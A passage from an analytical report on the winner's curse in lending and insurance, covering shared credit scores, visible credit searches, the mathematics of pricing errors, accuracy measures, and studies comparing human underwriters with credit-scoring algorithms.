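New banks' write-offs were low at first because loans take time to go bad. From the third year to the sixth, new banks wrote off about twice as large a share of their lending as mature banks did. This fits the theory, but there are other possible explanations. Shaffer thinks inexperience is an unlikely one, because regulators grant charters only to banks with experienced people in key positions. However, new banks may also grow too fast or lend to younger, riskier firms. A backlog of refused applicants also seems unlikely to still be raising losses in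 the ninth year. A later German study, *The Winner's Curse* (Kick, Pausch and Ruprecht, 2015), links abnormal write-offs to over-optimistic banks that lend too much, a slightly different mechanism.

Shaffer's other test avoids the problem of bank age. It used 2,864 banks that were more than five years old at the end of 1990, each operating in a single metropolitan area. Banks with more local competitors had higher charge-off rates. Going from five banks to six was associated with a rise of 0.027 percentage points, and going from nine to ten with a rise of 0.016 points. The effect shrinks as the number of banks grows, as it should if borrowers give up after a few refusals. Shaffer acknowledges that the data can't rule out other causes, and competition may make banks less strict.

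Both tests support the idea that refused borrowers go elsewhere and damage the next lender's loan book. But neither measures how accurately any bank screened its applicants, so they can't show whether the less accurate lenders suffered more, as competitive adverse selection would require.

### Shared credit scores

The winner's curse depends on lenders making different mistakes. If every lender uses the same score and cut-off, they all refuse the same people, so no lender ends up with another's rejects. In the example, a human lender that adopted the model lender's score and cut-off would refuse all 170 of the model lender's rejects, and only 2.4% of its loans would be bad.

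If 20 banks each use an independent test that is right 90% of the time, a bad borrower has an 88% chance of passing at least one. A single shared score would produce the same loss rate even if it were right only 53% of the time. Shaffer concluded that a bank in a crowded market may therefore want to use a standard credit score even if its own underwriters are more accurate.

Here the lender adopts a model to make the same mistakes as everyone else, rather than to catch up with a rival that predicts better, which was the reason given at the start of this report. A mediocre model will do if the other lenders use it. This is also a reason not to let underwriters overrule the score in an applicant's favour, since those exceptions would attract people whom all the other lenders had refused.

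The coin-toss comparison exaggerates the attraction, because a score that is right 53% of the time also turns away 47% of good borrowers, and the lender loses the interest they would have paid. Shaffer similarly notes that banks care about profits, not just loss rates. When most borrowers are good and the bad ones still repay most of what they owe, a bank may prefer its own test to a shared one that is nearly as accurate. Shaffer expects shared scores to appeal more in recessions, when defaults are common, and in markets with many lenders. A bank with a local monopoly would use one only if it were more accurate than its own analysis.

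Credit card lending in the United States fits this description. The market is national, so a cardholder can apply to many lenders, and card issuers adopted standard scores early. Shaffer's test of local competition also found a statistically significant effect on losses for commercial loans but not for consumer loans, where lenders already shared credit bureau data. However, the estimated effect for consumer loans was about five times as large as for commercial loans, and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The data are therefore compatible with either a strong winner's curse in consumer lending or none.

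Even when lenders see the same score, one bank may accept lower scores than another, and weaker borrowers will learn to go there. This needn't cause a winner's curse, because the bank can see how low the scores are and charge accordingly. The effect of better data is mixed when one lender also has private information. He, Huang and Parlatore (2024) find that turning soft information into data that both lenders can use reduces the weaker bank's winner's curse, but that more precise or more closely correlated hard signals often strengthen the specialised bank's advantage.

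### When lenders can see earlier applications

Another way to protect the second lender is to tell it about the first application. In some systems, credit reports record each time a lender asks to see them, so a recent request that did not lead to a loan may mean that another lender refused the borrower. But in 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority recommended "soft" searches, which other lenders cannot see. It was concerned that people would avoid shopping around if every application could count against them.

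Siciliani and Eccles compared the two systems in a model with one lender that screens and one that doesn't. When applications are hidden, the outcome is the one Hauswald and Marquez described. Both lenders make loans, and the uninformed lender accepts some of the borrowers its rival refused. If their funding costs are equal, only the informed lender earns a profit.

When lenders can see earlier applications, the uninformed lender refuses anyone who has already applied to the informed one, since that person must have failed the test. In the running example, the borrower can either take a certain loan from the blind lender at 11.1% or apply to the model lender, with an 83% chance of approval and no loan if rejected. The model lender has to offer a discount to make that risk worthwhile, which Siciliani and Eccles call the rejection premium. By their formula, the discount is about 2.8 percentage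 points here, so the model lender charges 8.3% and every borrower applies to it first.

When applications are visible, the screening lender's profit falls from €70,000 to about €47,000, which is why Siciliani and Eccles find that visible applications weaken the incentive to invest in better screening. The borrowers this lender approves pay less than they would if applications were hidden. But the 90 good borrowers it refuses by mistake get no loan, whereas the blind lender would have accepted some of them if it hadn't known they had been refused.

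When applications are visible, the blind lender avoids the winner's curse but makes no loans, so its expected profit is zero, as it is when applications are hidden. The human lender would be in a similar position with applicants the model lender had rejected. Knowing they had been refused, it would have to charge 44% even to those its own underwriters approved, and few would accept.

These results assume that borrowers don't know whether they are risky but can tell which lender screens better. Siciliani and Eccles think the second assumption is realistic in many markets, because a lender that uses new kinds of data often has to ask for a lot of information or for the borrower's consent. The model also assumes that anyone who has already visited the better lender was refused there. On a real credit report, a record of that visit could belong to someone who was offered a loan and turned it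 down.

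## How much a gap in accuracy costs the weaker firm

The model lender and the human lender made their mistakes when they decided whom to approve. A firm that accepts everyone can make the same kind of mistake when it sets prices. If it underestimates what a customer will cost, it quotes too low a price, and a customer who compares quotes is then more likely to choose it. The firm's losses depend on the size of its errors, the size of its rivals' errors, and whether the firms tend to make the same errors.

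### The lowest quote

Suppose two insurers estimate each driver's expected claims and add the same margin, and the driver takes the cheaper quote. Both insurers' errors are normally distributed and average zero, so each insurer's quotes are right on average across all the drivers it quotes. The errors are independent of each other and of the driver's true cost. Insurer A's errors have a standard deviation of $200, so about two thirds of its estimates are within $200 of the true figure. Insurer B's have a standard deviation of $100.

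But A insures only the drivers for whom its error is lower than B's. The difference between the two errors is also normal, with a standard deviation of √(200² + 100²), or $224. When a normal variable centred on zero is negative, it averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations below zero, so A's winning quotes are on average $178 below B's.

Part of that $178 comes from A quoting too little and part from B quoting too much. The two parts are proportional to the variances, 40,000 and 10,000, so A's own error accounts for 80% and A underprices the drivers it wins by $143. When B wins, its quote is also $178 below A's on average, but its own error accounts for only 20% of that, or $36. In general:

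A's average error on business it wins = −σ_A² × √(2/π) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)

With a margin of $100, A loses $43 on each driver and B earns $64. Each insurer wins half the drivers, at the same average cost per driver, so A's sales and claims per driver would both look normal. A loses money because its premiums are too low, whereas the single-price insurers in the earlier examples lost money because their remaining customers cost more.

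### How much of the loss comes from the gap

Two equally accurate insurers also underprice the business they win. If both insurers' errors have a standard deviation of $200, each underprices by an average of $113 a driver. If B reduces its standard deviation to $100, A's loss grows by only $30 a driver. Even a rival with perfect estimates would raise A's loss to only $160, so A would lose most of that amount to a competitor as inaccurate as itself.

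The formula changes if the two insurers tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they use similar data and lack the same facts. If their errors have correlation ρ, the numerator becomes σ_A² − ρσ_Aσ_B, and the sum under the square root decreases by 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

| Insurer's standard deviation | Rival's standard deviation | Underpricing if errors are independent | Underpricing if their correlation is 0.8 |
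|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $200 | $113 | $50 |
| $200 | $100 | $143 | $143 |
| $100 | $100 | $56 | $25 |
| $100 | $200 | $36 | −$36 (it overprices) |

Correlation between the insurers' errors more than halves the loss when they are equally accurate, but it doesn't reduce the weaker insurer's loss when they are not. The accuracy gap now costs A, the weaker insurer, $92 a driver instead of $30. B does better than it did without correlation, and it overprices the drivers it wins. When B's estimate is $10 too low, A's is $16 too low on average, so A tends to win that driver. B mostly wins when both estimates are too high and A's is higher.

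The loss on each policy won rises with the number of competing insurers. The Winner's Curse GIRO Working Party (2009), a group of actuaries in Britain, derived this loss for any number of equally accurate insurers as ξ × σ × √(1 − ρ). Here σ is the standard deviation of each insurer's pricing error, ρ is the correlation between insurers' errors, and ξ is 0.564 for two insurers, 0.846 for three and 1.163 for five. If the errors are independent and σ is $200, the loss is $113 with two insurers, $169 with three and $233 with five. In the working party's simulation, insurers aim for a loss ratio of 70% and their quotes have a standard deviation of 10%. Two insurers end up with a loss ratio of 74.2%, and ten with 82.8%, although none of them has changed its prices.

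An inaccurate insurer also wins more than its share once it has several rivals, because it produces more of the very low quotes. If another insurer as accurate as B enters the example with independent errors, A wins 40% of drivers and underprices them by $179. Its managers could easily mistake the extra sales for success. An accurate insurer loses sales, but it can afford to cut its prices. In one of the working party's simulations, an insurer with half the usual error competes against six others. Cutting its prices by 4% restores its market share, and its loss ratio is still lower than theirs.

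### Adding a margin for the curse

An insurer that knows it underprices the business it wins can charge more, but it then wins only the drivers whose costs it has underestimated most. If B adds $36 to its estimates and A adds $143, their average errors in the example, A wins 32% of drivers. It underestimates their costs by an average of $201, so it still loses almost $60 on each. A would need to add about $298 to break even, and would then insure only 12% of drivers. B would insure the other 88% and earn about $25 on each.

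The Winner's Curse GIRO Working Party found the same in a market of four equally accurate insurers. When one of them raises its prices by 10%, its loss ratio falls from 78.1% to 75.3%, rather than to the 71.0% that a simple calculation suggests, and its market share drops from 25% to 8%.

An insurer should also add a larger margin to lower estimates, rather than a flat margin to all of them, because it has the most reason to doubt its lowest estimates. In the working party's model of two equally informed insurers with independent estimates, each insurer's best strategy is to lower its quote by only $67 when its estimate falls by $100.

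### Customers who do not take the lowest quote

If half the drivers got a quote from only one insurer, A's pricing errors on them would average zero, and its average underpricing across all its drivers would halve to about $71. A strong brand also helps. In the working party's simulations, an insurer that keeps a customer whenever its quote is within 5% of the cheapest has a lower loss ratio and a larger market share than its competitors.

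How often customers take the lowest quote varies widely. On a British auction site for vehicle fleet insurance, the lowest bid won about 90% of the time. But of 33 brokers who answered the working party's survey, only 11 said they always placed business with the cheapest insurer. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, found that home and motor insurers had raised prices for renewing customers, and that some had discouraged customers from looking elsewhere by making automatic renewals hard to cancel.

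The working party collected real household insurance quotes and built an imaginary price-comparison site on which every customer took the cheapest. The average loss ratio was 60% with one insurer, 67% with two and 97% with 39. As competitors joined, one insurer kept a good loss ratio, while another's was healthy at first but deteriorated quickly. For motor insurance, the average rose from 90% with one insurer to 123% with 51. These figures probably overstate the winner's curse, because quotes also differ when insurers have different running costs or want different customers.

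### How firms measure accuracy

Lenders usually measure accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw a version of this curve, a lender ranks borrowers from riskiest to safest and plots the share of all defaults among the riskiest 1%, 2% and so on. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a worse score than a randomly chosen borrower who repays, so it is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Lenders often report twice the area minus 1, called the Gini coefficient or accuracy ratio. For a lender that only approves or refuses, the area is the average of the share of good borrowers it approves and the share of bad ones it refuses. In the earlier example, the model lender has an area of 0.85 and the human lender 0.70.

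The area depends only on the order of the scores. If a lender halved its estimate of every borrower's chance of default, the area would stay the same, but the lender would charge too little for the risk.

Insurers need other measures because their claims vary in size. To make a lift chart, an actuary sorts customers by predicted cost, divides them into perhaps ten equal groups and plots what each group actually cost. A steeper rise means the model better separates cheap customers from expensive ones. To compare two models, the actuary can sort customers by the ratio of the two predictions, group them again and check which model comes closer to each group's actual claims. The groups at either end matter most in competition because the two models would produce the most different quotes for those customers.

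*Summarizing Insurance Scores Using a Gini Index* (Frees, Meyers and Cummings, 2011) proposes a measure that comes closer to showing what a rival could take. The actuary divides each customer's score under a new model by their current premium and sorts customers from the lowest ratio to the highest, so that those who are overcharged according to the new model come first. The actuary then plots the cumulative share of claims against the cumulative share of premiums. The index is twice the area between this curve and a diagonal line.

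Of the 1,000 drivers who all paid $1,000, half have expected claims of $500 and half $1,500. A rival's model that can tell them apart ranks the low-risk drivers first. They account for 50% of the premiums but only 25% of the claims, so the index is 0.25. If the insurer already charged each group its expected claims, a rival that used a single price as its score would get an index of zero, because it could not find anyone who was overcharged. Zhang's *gini*, the documentation for a software version of the index, describes testing each candidate model against all the others in this way and choosing the least vulnerable one.

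*Insurance Ratemaking and a Gini Index* (Frees and Meyers, 2014) shows that the Gini index is proportional to a correlation between the score-to-premium ratio and the profit on customers whose data the actuary did not use to build the model. However, an insurer can compute the index only for models it has built or bought. The index may be low even while the insurer is losing its best customers to a competitor with data the insurer has never seen.

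Entrants in a 2021 insurance pricing game found that accuracy alone was a poor guide for choosing a model. Imperial College London and several actuarial bodies helped to organise the game, which ran a simulated market on the AIcrowd platform using real motor insurance data, according to CAS's *Actuarial Organizations Launch a Global Data Science Competition*. The runner-up among more than 200 teams, glep, chose between models mainly by testing them in a small imitation of the market, as described in *pricing_game_submit*. This entry won 19% of the market and made a profit of 90,108. A contributor to the forum discussion *uncertainty quantification type models* described a team that based some of its prices on unusually large claims and won very little business and made very little profit in two of the weekly rounds. These are entrants' own accounts, and they don't include how profit varied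 with accuracy across all the teams.

### Simulations of competing banks

Several economists have tried to estimate how a difference in ROC area affects profit. Stein (2005) combined ROC analysis with loan pricing in *The relationship between default prediction and lending profits*. In *Economic benefit of powerful credit scoring*, Blochlinger and Leippold (2006) simulated three banks that each price loans by their own scores while borrowers choose the best offer. A bank that raised its Gini coefficient by 0.033 earned 34.3% more profit.

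Agarwal and Taffler (2006), in *Comparing the performance of market-based and accounting-based bankruptcy prediction models*, applied the same method to real companies. They imagined two banks competing to lend £100 billion. One used the z-score, a formula from 1977 that combines four accounting ratios, and the other used a newer kind of model that infers risk from share prices. Each bank refused the worst 5% of companies by its own ranking and charged the rest a credit spread, the part of the interest rate that covers risk:

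spread = (probability of failure / probability of survival) × share of the loan lost in a failure + 0.3%

If a lender loses 40% of the loan when a company fails, a company with a 5% chance of failing would pay a spread of about 2.4%. Each company borrowed from the bank that offered it the lower spread. The z-score bank won 53% of the market, compared with 46% for the other bank. It also lent to fewer of the companies that failed and made 44% more profit.

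The two models' ROC areas did not differ by a statistically significant amount, which Agarwal and Taffler take as a sign of how much small differences in accuracy are worth. But only 103 of their 2,006 companies failed. The z-score bank lent to 33% of those 103 and the other bank to 40%, a difference of about seven companies. The result could have reversed if a few different companies had failed, so a bank should hesitate to pay much for a model on this kind of evidence.

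Kochański (2019), in *Economics of Credit Scoring Management*, simulated ten banks that predict defaults equally well and charge three percentage points more than the default rate they expect. If each of a million borrowers goes to one bank at random, every bank makes a profit. If borrowers compare three offers, all ten banks lose money until they raise their rates to match the defaults they now see. Kochański then made one bank's predictions more accurate, raising its Gini coefficient from 0.54 to 0.64. After all the banks had adjusted their rates, that bank's profit had risen by about 84% and it made 17% of the loans.

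Each of the other nine banks lost much less than the improved bank gained, although together they lost more. Their average profit fell by only about 14%, because they shared the loss and could still charge enough to cover their defaults. A single bank that hadn't improved when the other nine had would presumably lose more. It might also have trouble seeing the problem in its own records, because the banks' scores look more accurate on the loans they make than on all borrowers. When borrowers compared offers at the original rates, the scores' Gini coefficient was about 0.54 across the market but between 0.56 and 0.61 on each bank's own loans.

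In *A Simulation Model for Risk and Pricing Competition*, Kochański (2021) used a later version of the model and found that each extra 0.01 on the Gini coefficient raises profit by about 11%, and that the effect depends heavily on how many offers borrowers compare. That is close to Blochlinger and Leippold's result, but this is weak confirmation because Kochański built on their model. The risk managers Kochański talked to expected only 1 or 2%. They may underestimate what better scores are worth, as Kochański suggests, but they also deal with borrowers who choose a bank for its brand or because they already have an account there, whereas everyone in the simulation takes the lowest rate they find.

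### Evidence from loan platforms

*Platform Perils* (Reite and Prestmo, 2023) compares unsecured loans that a bank made through an online lending platform with loans it made directly to customers. The bank systematically underestimated the risk of platform applicants and lost a disproportionate number of profitable customers on the platform. Simulations of banks with similar risk models produced the same pattern, and Reite and Prestmo advise banks to adjust models built on direct lending before using them on a platform. Comparing two channels of one bank is a good way to isolate the effect of competition, although platform users may also be riskier in ways the bank's data miss. The study does not show how much of the loss a more accurate model would have prevented.

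Lenders can suffer from the winner's curse even when algorithms, rather than human underwriters, set their rates. Carmichael (2017), in *The Winner's Curse in an Online Lending Market*, studied Lending Club and Prosper, two American online lenders that set rates by algorithm. To find people who had applied to both, Carmichael matched applications by date, town and length of employment, using only small towns to avoid false matches. Borrowers whom Lending Club had rejected were twice as likely to default on a Prosper loan as other Prosper borrowers with the same loan amount, term and interest rate. Borrowers whose applications Prosper had cancelled were 75% more likely to default at Lending Club. Each lender's decisions contained information that the other's algorithm had not captured.

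## Whether human underwriters judge risk less accurately than models

The human lender in the earlier examples was less accurate than the model lender only by assumption. Real lenders can leave the decision to an underwriter, leave it to a model, or have a model recommend a decision that a person can change. A model that is more accurate than underwriters working alone might be more accurate still with an underwriter checking it, so evidence that underwriters judge risk less accurately than models isn't necessarily evidence against human review.

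### When a reviewer improves on a model

A reviewer can improve a model's estimate only by knowing something about its errors. Suppose a model estimates what drivers will claim, and its errors average zero with a standard deviation of $100. A reviewer interviews each driver and adjusts the estimate. The adjustments have a correlation of 0.3 with the amounts the model missed, so they go in the right direction somewhat more often than not. The typical error after review is then:

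√(σ_m² + σ_a² − 2rσ_mσ_a + b²)

Here σ_m is the standard deviation of the model's errors, σ_a is that of the reviewer's adjustments, and r is the correlation of 0.3. Any constant bias, such as a habit of lowering every quote slightly to close the sale, is b.

| Standard deviation of adjustments | Habitual discount | Typical error after review |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $100 |
| $30 | $0 | $95 |
| $60 | $0 | $100 |
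| $100 | $0 | $118 |
| $30 | $30 | $100 |

The reviewer's adjustments are equally well informed in all four cases. Small adjustments reduce the error by 5%. Large ones increase it by 18%, which would raise the firm's underpricing from $56 to $72 a driver in the earlier market of two insurers. A habitual $30 discount cancels the benefit of the interview. An unbiased reviewer helps only if the adjustments are smaller than 2r times the model's typical error, which is $60 here.

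A reviewer with no extra information has a correlation of zero and can only make predictions less accurate. In a parallel from medicine, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that giving radiologists an AI system's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them information about the case that the system lacked did.

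### An experiment with 140,000 car loans

The best comparison of underwriters with an algorithm comes from a large American car lender. Car dealers send a buyer's loan application to several lenders, which bid for the loan. In 2013 this lender launched an algorithm that could decide on applications and bid without human help, and it randomly assigned each application to the algorithm or to an underwriter. In *Rise of the Machines* (2025), Jansen, Nguyen and Shams study the roughly 140,000 loans from about 2 million applications between 2013 and 2019. The algorithm's loans were 10.2% more profitable than the underwriters' loans, and 6.8% fewer of them defaulted.

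In absolute terms, the algorithm raised profit by 2.7 percentage points, from 26.4% of the money invested, and cut defaults by 1.6 points, from about 23.5%. The borrowers were risky and paid an average interest rate of about 19%. Profit here is what borrowers paid plus what the lender recovered after defaults, minus what the lender paid for the loan. It leaves out underwriters' salaries, so the 10.2% gain doesn't come from employing fewer people.

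Jansen and colleagues describe the algorithm as an equation for the risk of default, with coefficients from a regression, which is simple by today's standards. The underwriters looked at similar facts, but they followed guidelines that sorted loans into risk tiers, with one interest rate for each tier. A borrower near the bottom of a tier therefore paid the same rate as a safer borrower near the top. So the experiment partly compared an equation with coarse pricing rules, and the underwriters might have done better with narrower tiers.

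The human underwriters also charged 0.44 percentage points less interest than the algorithm did. A lower bid is more likely to win the loan, and underwriters had a reason to want to win. They earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed, according to Indarte (2021), a discussion of the study that is also titled *Rise of the Machines*. If a typical loan amounts to lending the full sum for two years, the algorithm's higher rate would add almost 0.9 points of profit, or about a third of its advantage.

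The effect of these incentives is clearest at one of the lender's limits. High-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value needed an exception and had to pay a higher rate. Underwriters' loans bunched just below 125%. Among loans just under the limit, the algorithm's were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years than the underwriters'. The underwriters may have made these loans knowing they were bad.

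The algorithm's advantage over human underwriters was smaller with safer borrowers. Its profit was 4.1 points higher than theirs in the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores, but only 1.9 points higher in the quarter with the highest. On low-risk loans that were also simple to assess, the underwriters and the algorithm performed about equally well. Jansen and colleagues suggest that complex cases contain more than people can take in. Indarte asks whether complex loans are also easier to manipulate, in which case incentives could produce the same pattern.

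Random assignment made the two sets of applications comparable, but the two sets of loans may not be, because the data leave out applicants whom the lender refused, as Indarte points out, and the loans include only bids that won. Underwriters bid lower, so some of the extra defaults may come from the winner's curse, which could occur even if people and the algorithm ranked borrowers by risk equally well. The lender loses money either way, but it could fix a pricing problem by changing how it pays underwriters or by no longer letting them set the interest rate.

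### What loan officers miss and what they add

Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, examines judgment more directly. A large Chinese lender to small businesses randomly assigned borrowers to loan officers, who saw each borrower's accounts and personal details, could phone to ask questions, and then decided how much to lend. Liu trained a machine learning model on some of the lender's records to predict repayment. In the remaining records, Liu calculated that profit would have been at least 38% higher if the borrowers whom the model rated more likely to repay had received the larger loans. This calculation uses past loans, not a live trial, and depends on estimating how borrowers would have behaved with loans of a different size.

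Liu trained a separate model to imitate each officer and show how they made decisions. Officers used between 25 and 56 variables, while the model that predicted repayment used 147. Officers also mostly added up the facts linearly and missed combinations that the repayment model detected.

Loan officers also overreacted to striking figures. The accounts of 28% of borrowers who later defaulted contained an alarming number, compared with 16% of those who did not default. Such a number was a real warning sign, but officers cut the loan by more than it justified.

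The imitation models could not fully explain the officers' decisions, and the unexplained part also predicted repayment. Liu interprets that part as soft information from phone calls and photographs. Officers gathered more of this information after seeing an unusual number, perhaps because it gave them something to ask about.

The lender would lose this information if it fired the officers. Liu therefore retrained the model on loans from the officers who were best at gathering soft information, so that it gave more weight to recorded facts that tend to go with a useful impression. This version made better decisions than either the officers or the original model. It needs no officer to make each decision, but it was trained on officers' work, so the lender would presumably need to keep some of them to update it.

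An earlier experiment, published in 2020, suggested where human discretion is worth having. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with 428 trade creditors, which are businesses that let customers pay later. All received credit scores and suggested credit limits from the same machine learning system. A random half also had an on-screen slider to adjust the suggestion using their own expertise and private information.

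The businesses with the slider departed more from the system's suggestions, and their customers' payment behaviour and credit scores improved compared with the other group's. Credit risk improved among very opaque customers, meaning private firms with no public accounts or social media presence, but the slider made no difference for other customers.

When several suppliers competed for a customer, the businesses with the slider took on worse credit risks but won more orders. That may have been a sensible trade for a supplier that profits from its goods as well as from repayment, but a lender that earns only interest would have less to gain. People made the final decision in both groups, so the experiment compares more discretion with less and doesn't show how the system would have done alone.

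### A lender that brought people back

At one lender in Zhejiang, China, loan officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020, and a model decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the model has made a recommendation and an officer has had the final say. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why the company hired loan officers again. Regulators capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer make up for high risk by charging more. Competition, which is supposed to drive out human judgment, had also intensified, and it led the company to seek a broader range of small businesses, for which soft information was likely to matter more.

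The model uses more than 20,000 variables and machine learning methods including gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The officer reads the model's report and spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. The officer then decides whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what rate.

Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers did not defer much to the model. They lent an average of about 162,000 yuan, compared with the 127,000 the model suggested, and charged 14.5% interest instead of the suggested 18.2%. About 61% of the loans went to applicants the model had recommended refusing.

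Review by officers raised profit by an average of 0.2% of the amount lent. The median was about the same, but the effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the amount lent. Chen and colleagues report that officers improved on the model in 57% of cases. For applicants the model would have refused, these figures assume that the company would otherwise have lent the money to other borrowers at the previous month's average rate. The model's suggested rates for those applicants were higher on average, so using them instead would lower the estimated benefit of review and could make the average negative. The data therefore don't show whether review helped this company overall.

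More seriously, the calculation doesn't test whether officers predict default better than the model. Nobody can observe how a borrower would have behaved under the model's terms, so Chen and colleagues assume the same chance of default under the officer's terms and the model's. Any larger loan to a borrower who repays then counts as an improvement, but the calculation leaves out any reduction in risk when an officer lends less to a shaky borrower. The company recovers the principal on nearly all its loans, partly by contacting defaulters' relatives and business associates, so the records contain few real losses to learn from.

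### The applicants who never appear in the data

The company's records also contain only approved loans, because Chinese privacy law bars it from keeping data on people it refuses. Chen and colleagues think this matters little, since officers rarely refuse anyone the model would accept. But vetoing loans is one of a reviewer's main jobs, and a few good or bad vetoes could matter more than many small changes to the interest rate.

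The problem affects most research on lending, because a lender doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The model lender in the earlier example would approve 810 good borrowers and 20 bad ones. If a reviewer vetoes 50 of these loans, including 10 to bad borrowers, the share of bad loans falls from 2.4% to 1.3%. At 5% interest, the lender avoids €10,000 in losses and gives up €2,000 in interest from the 40 good borrowers, so the vetoes leave it €8,000 better off.

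If only one of the 50 was bad, the vetoes cost the lender about €1,450 more than they saved. The share of bad loans stays at 2.4%, and the lender can't see the mistake in its loan records. A lender could find out by granting a small random sample of the loans its reviewers want to refuse and accepting the losses.

### Interviews, pay and tired officers

The average effect of review at the Zhejiang company is uncertain, but how the effect varies between loans gives some idea of when officers are useful. This table shows how much more or less an officer contributed when each circumstance was present than when it was absent, in percentage points of the amount lent.

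| Circumstance | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| Officer wrote unusually long notes | +0.37 |
| Officer noted the prospects of the business | +0.22 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 |
| Officer approved the loan in the busiest hours | −0.23 |
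| Officer approved the loan close to a national holiday | −0.39 |
| Officer asked for facts the model had already processed | −0.48 |
| Employee who handled the application worked in a remote area | −0.60 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same place | −1.00 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

Loan officers' judgment helps when it draws on information a model would struggle to find in a database, such as whether a borrower's son would help with repayments. Favouritism towards people from home and pressure to keep up with colleagues make their decisions worse, and both are problems of incentives. The company added to the pressure by showing each officer's progress on a large screen in the meeting room. Officers also made worse decisions in busy hours and around holidays, which suggests fatigue.

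Chen and colleagues attribute two of the other losses to distrust of the model. One officer told them that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model."

I would not put much weight on the largest figure in the table, the one for borrowers with other loans.

An officer who lends less to someone already in debt may be preventing a default, but the calculation counts the smaller loan only as lost profit. When Chen and colleagues capped the amount borrowed at the model's suggested limit, the lost profit shrank by more than half. The benefits of soft information also shrank, and only the benefit for explaining lawsuits and cash flows remained clearly significant. None of the circumstances explains more than about 2% of the variation between loans.

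In July 2024 the company changed how it evaluated officers, giving the default rate of their loans the same weight as the number they approved. The penalty for lending to borrowers from their home areas fell from 1.57 points to 0.31, and the benefit of noting family support rose from 0.20 to 0.79. But loans from the busiest hours, which had been no worse than others, were now 0.60 points worse, perhaps because officers who take more care over each case tire sooner.

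The officers' advantage may also be easier to automate than it looks. Chen and colleagues had research assistants label 2,000 of the notes by hand, then used a language model to sort the notes by topic. Once an officer has written down that a son is willing to help, a model can use that fact too. An officer still has to get the family to talk and judge whether the promise is credible, unless a newer AI system can also conduct the interview.

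Reviewers also do better when they can see why the model made its recommendation. *The Power of Disagreement* reports a field experiment that varied whether loan officers saw the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, describes it in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, a 2026 ASU News interview. Officers who saw the factors did not overrule the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases to overrule, especially when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

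Frequent disagreement made decisions worse, as with the reviewer who makes $100 adjustments. In a related experiment at an Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang found in *1 + 1 > 2?* that officers' decisions improved significantly when they had both a lot of information and the machine's explanations.

When a model is more accurate, reviewers have fewer errors to find and less reason to look for them. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of recruiters, Dell'Acqua argues that people can therefore make worse decisions with a very good algorithm than with a mediocre one. A firm that improves its model without changing its review process may end up paying reviewers who simply accept the model's output.

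### Car loans after the COVID-19 shock

A model is trained on data from past borrowers, so it should predict worst when borrowers' behavior suddenly changes. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) tests this with American car loans from 2018 to 2022. Lenders differ widely in how much they automate. Capital One and Ford Credit rely almost entirely on automated decisions, Nissan's finance company underwrites more than half its loans manually, and Fifth Third Bank uses only human underwriters. Each lender's share of automated decisions barely changed over the period, which is hard to reconcile with strong competitive pressure to automate.

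Lenders normally give human underwriters the harder cases, so a simple comparison of automated and manual loans would be unfair. Khoei instead compares borrowers just above and just below the credit scores at which the chance of an automated decision jumps, which are 720 at Nissan and 660 and 700 at Volkswagen. These borrowers should be nearly alike. Before the pandemic, automated and manual loans near the cut-offs defaulted at similar rates. Among loans made after it began, automated ones were 14.3 percentage points more likely than manual ones to default within three years.

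That estimate is too large to take at face value, since only 2.7% of all the loans near the cut-offs defaulted within three years. Crossing a cut-off raised the chance of an automated decision by only about 8 percentage points overall, and by less after the pandemic began. Estimating the effect of automation therefore means multiplying any difference in defaults at the cut-off by 12 or more, which also magnifies any other small difference between the borrowers.

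Khoei's comparison of whole lenders gives a more believable estimate. After the pandemic began, three-year default rates at fully automated lenders rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to lenders that used both people and models. That is still large compared with the market's three-year default rate of 4.7%. But each group included only a few lenders, and the groups had different customers to begin with.

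The loan terms suggest what went wrong. Compared with manual loans, automated ones became larger and longer and covered more of the car's value. Government support had temporarily raised many people's credit scores, and the models had no post-pandemic repayment data to correct for this. Khoei thinks underwriters discounted the inflated scores and anticipated layoffs, but the data don't show why they set the terms they did. Automated loans also became relatively more expensive, which may have caused some of the defaults.

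The increase in defaults at automated lenders was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value. In the experiment by Jansen and colleagues, the algorithm had its biggest advantage on borrowers with low credit scores. A lender that automates its riskiest lending may therefore gain the most in ordinary years but also lose the most in a crisis.

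The gap later narrowed, probably because lenders updated their models. Lenders that used both methods moved only 2.6% of their loans from automated to manual decisions during the pandemic, because they had few spare underwriters and training new ones takes time. A lender that wants to use human judgment in a crisis therefore has to keep enough trained underwriters on staff beforehand.

### Which lenders a better-informed rival could exploit

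A lender that relies only on underwriters should lose the most from competitive adverse selection when its applicants are risky and complicated, its underwriters earn more by closing loans, and the economy resembles the past. A competitor could then pick out the safer applicants with a model as simple as the car lender's regression. With simple, low-risk applicants, underwriters seem to be accurate enough that a competitor would gain little by using a model.

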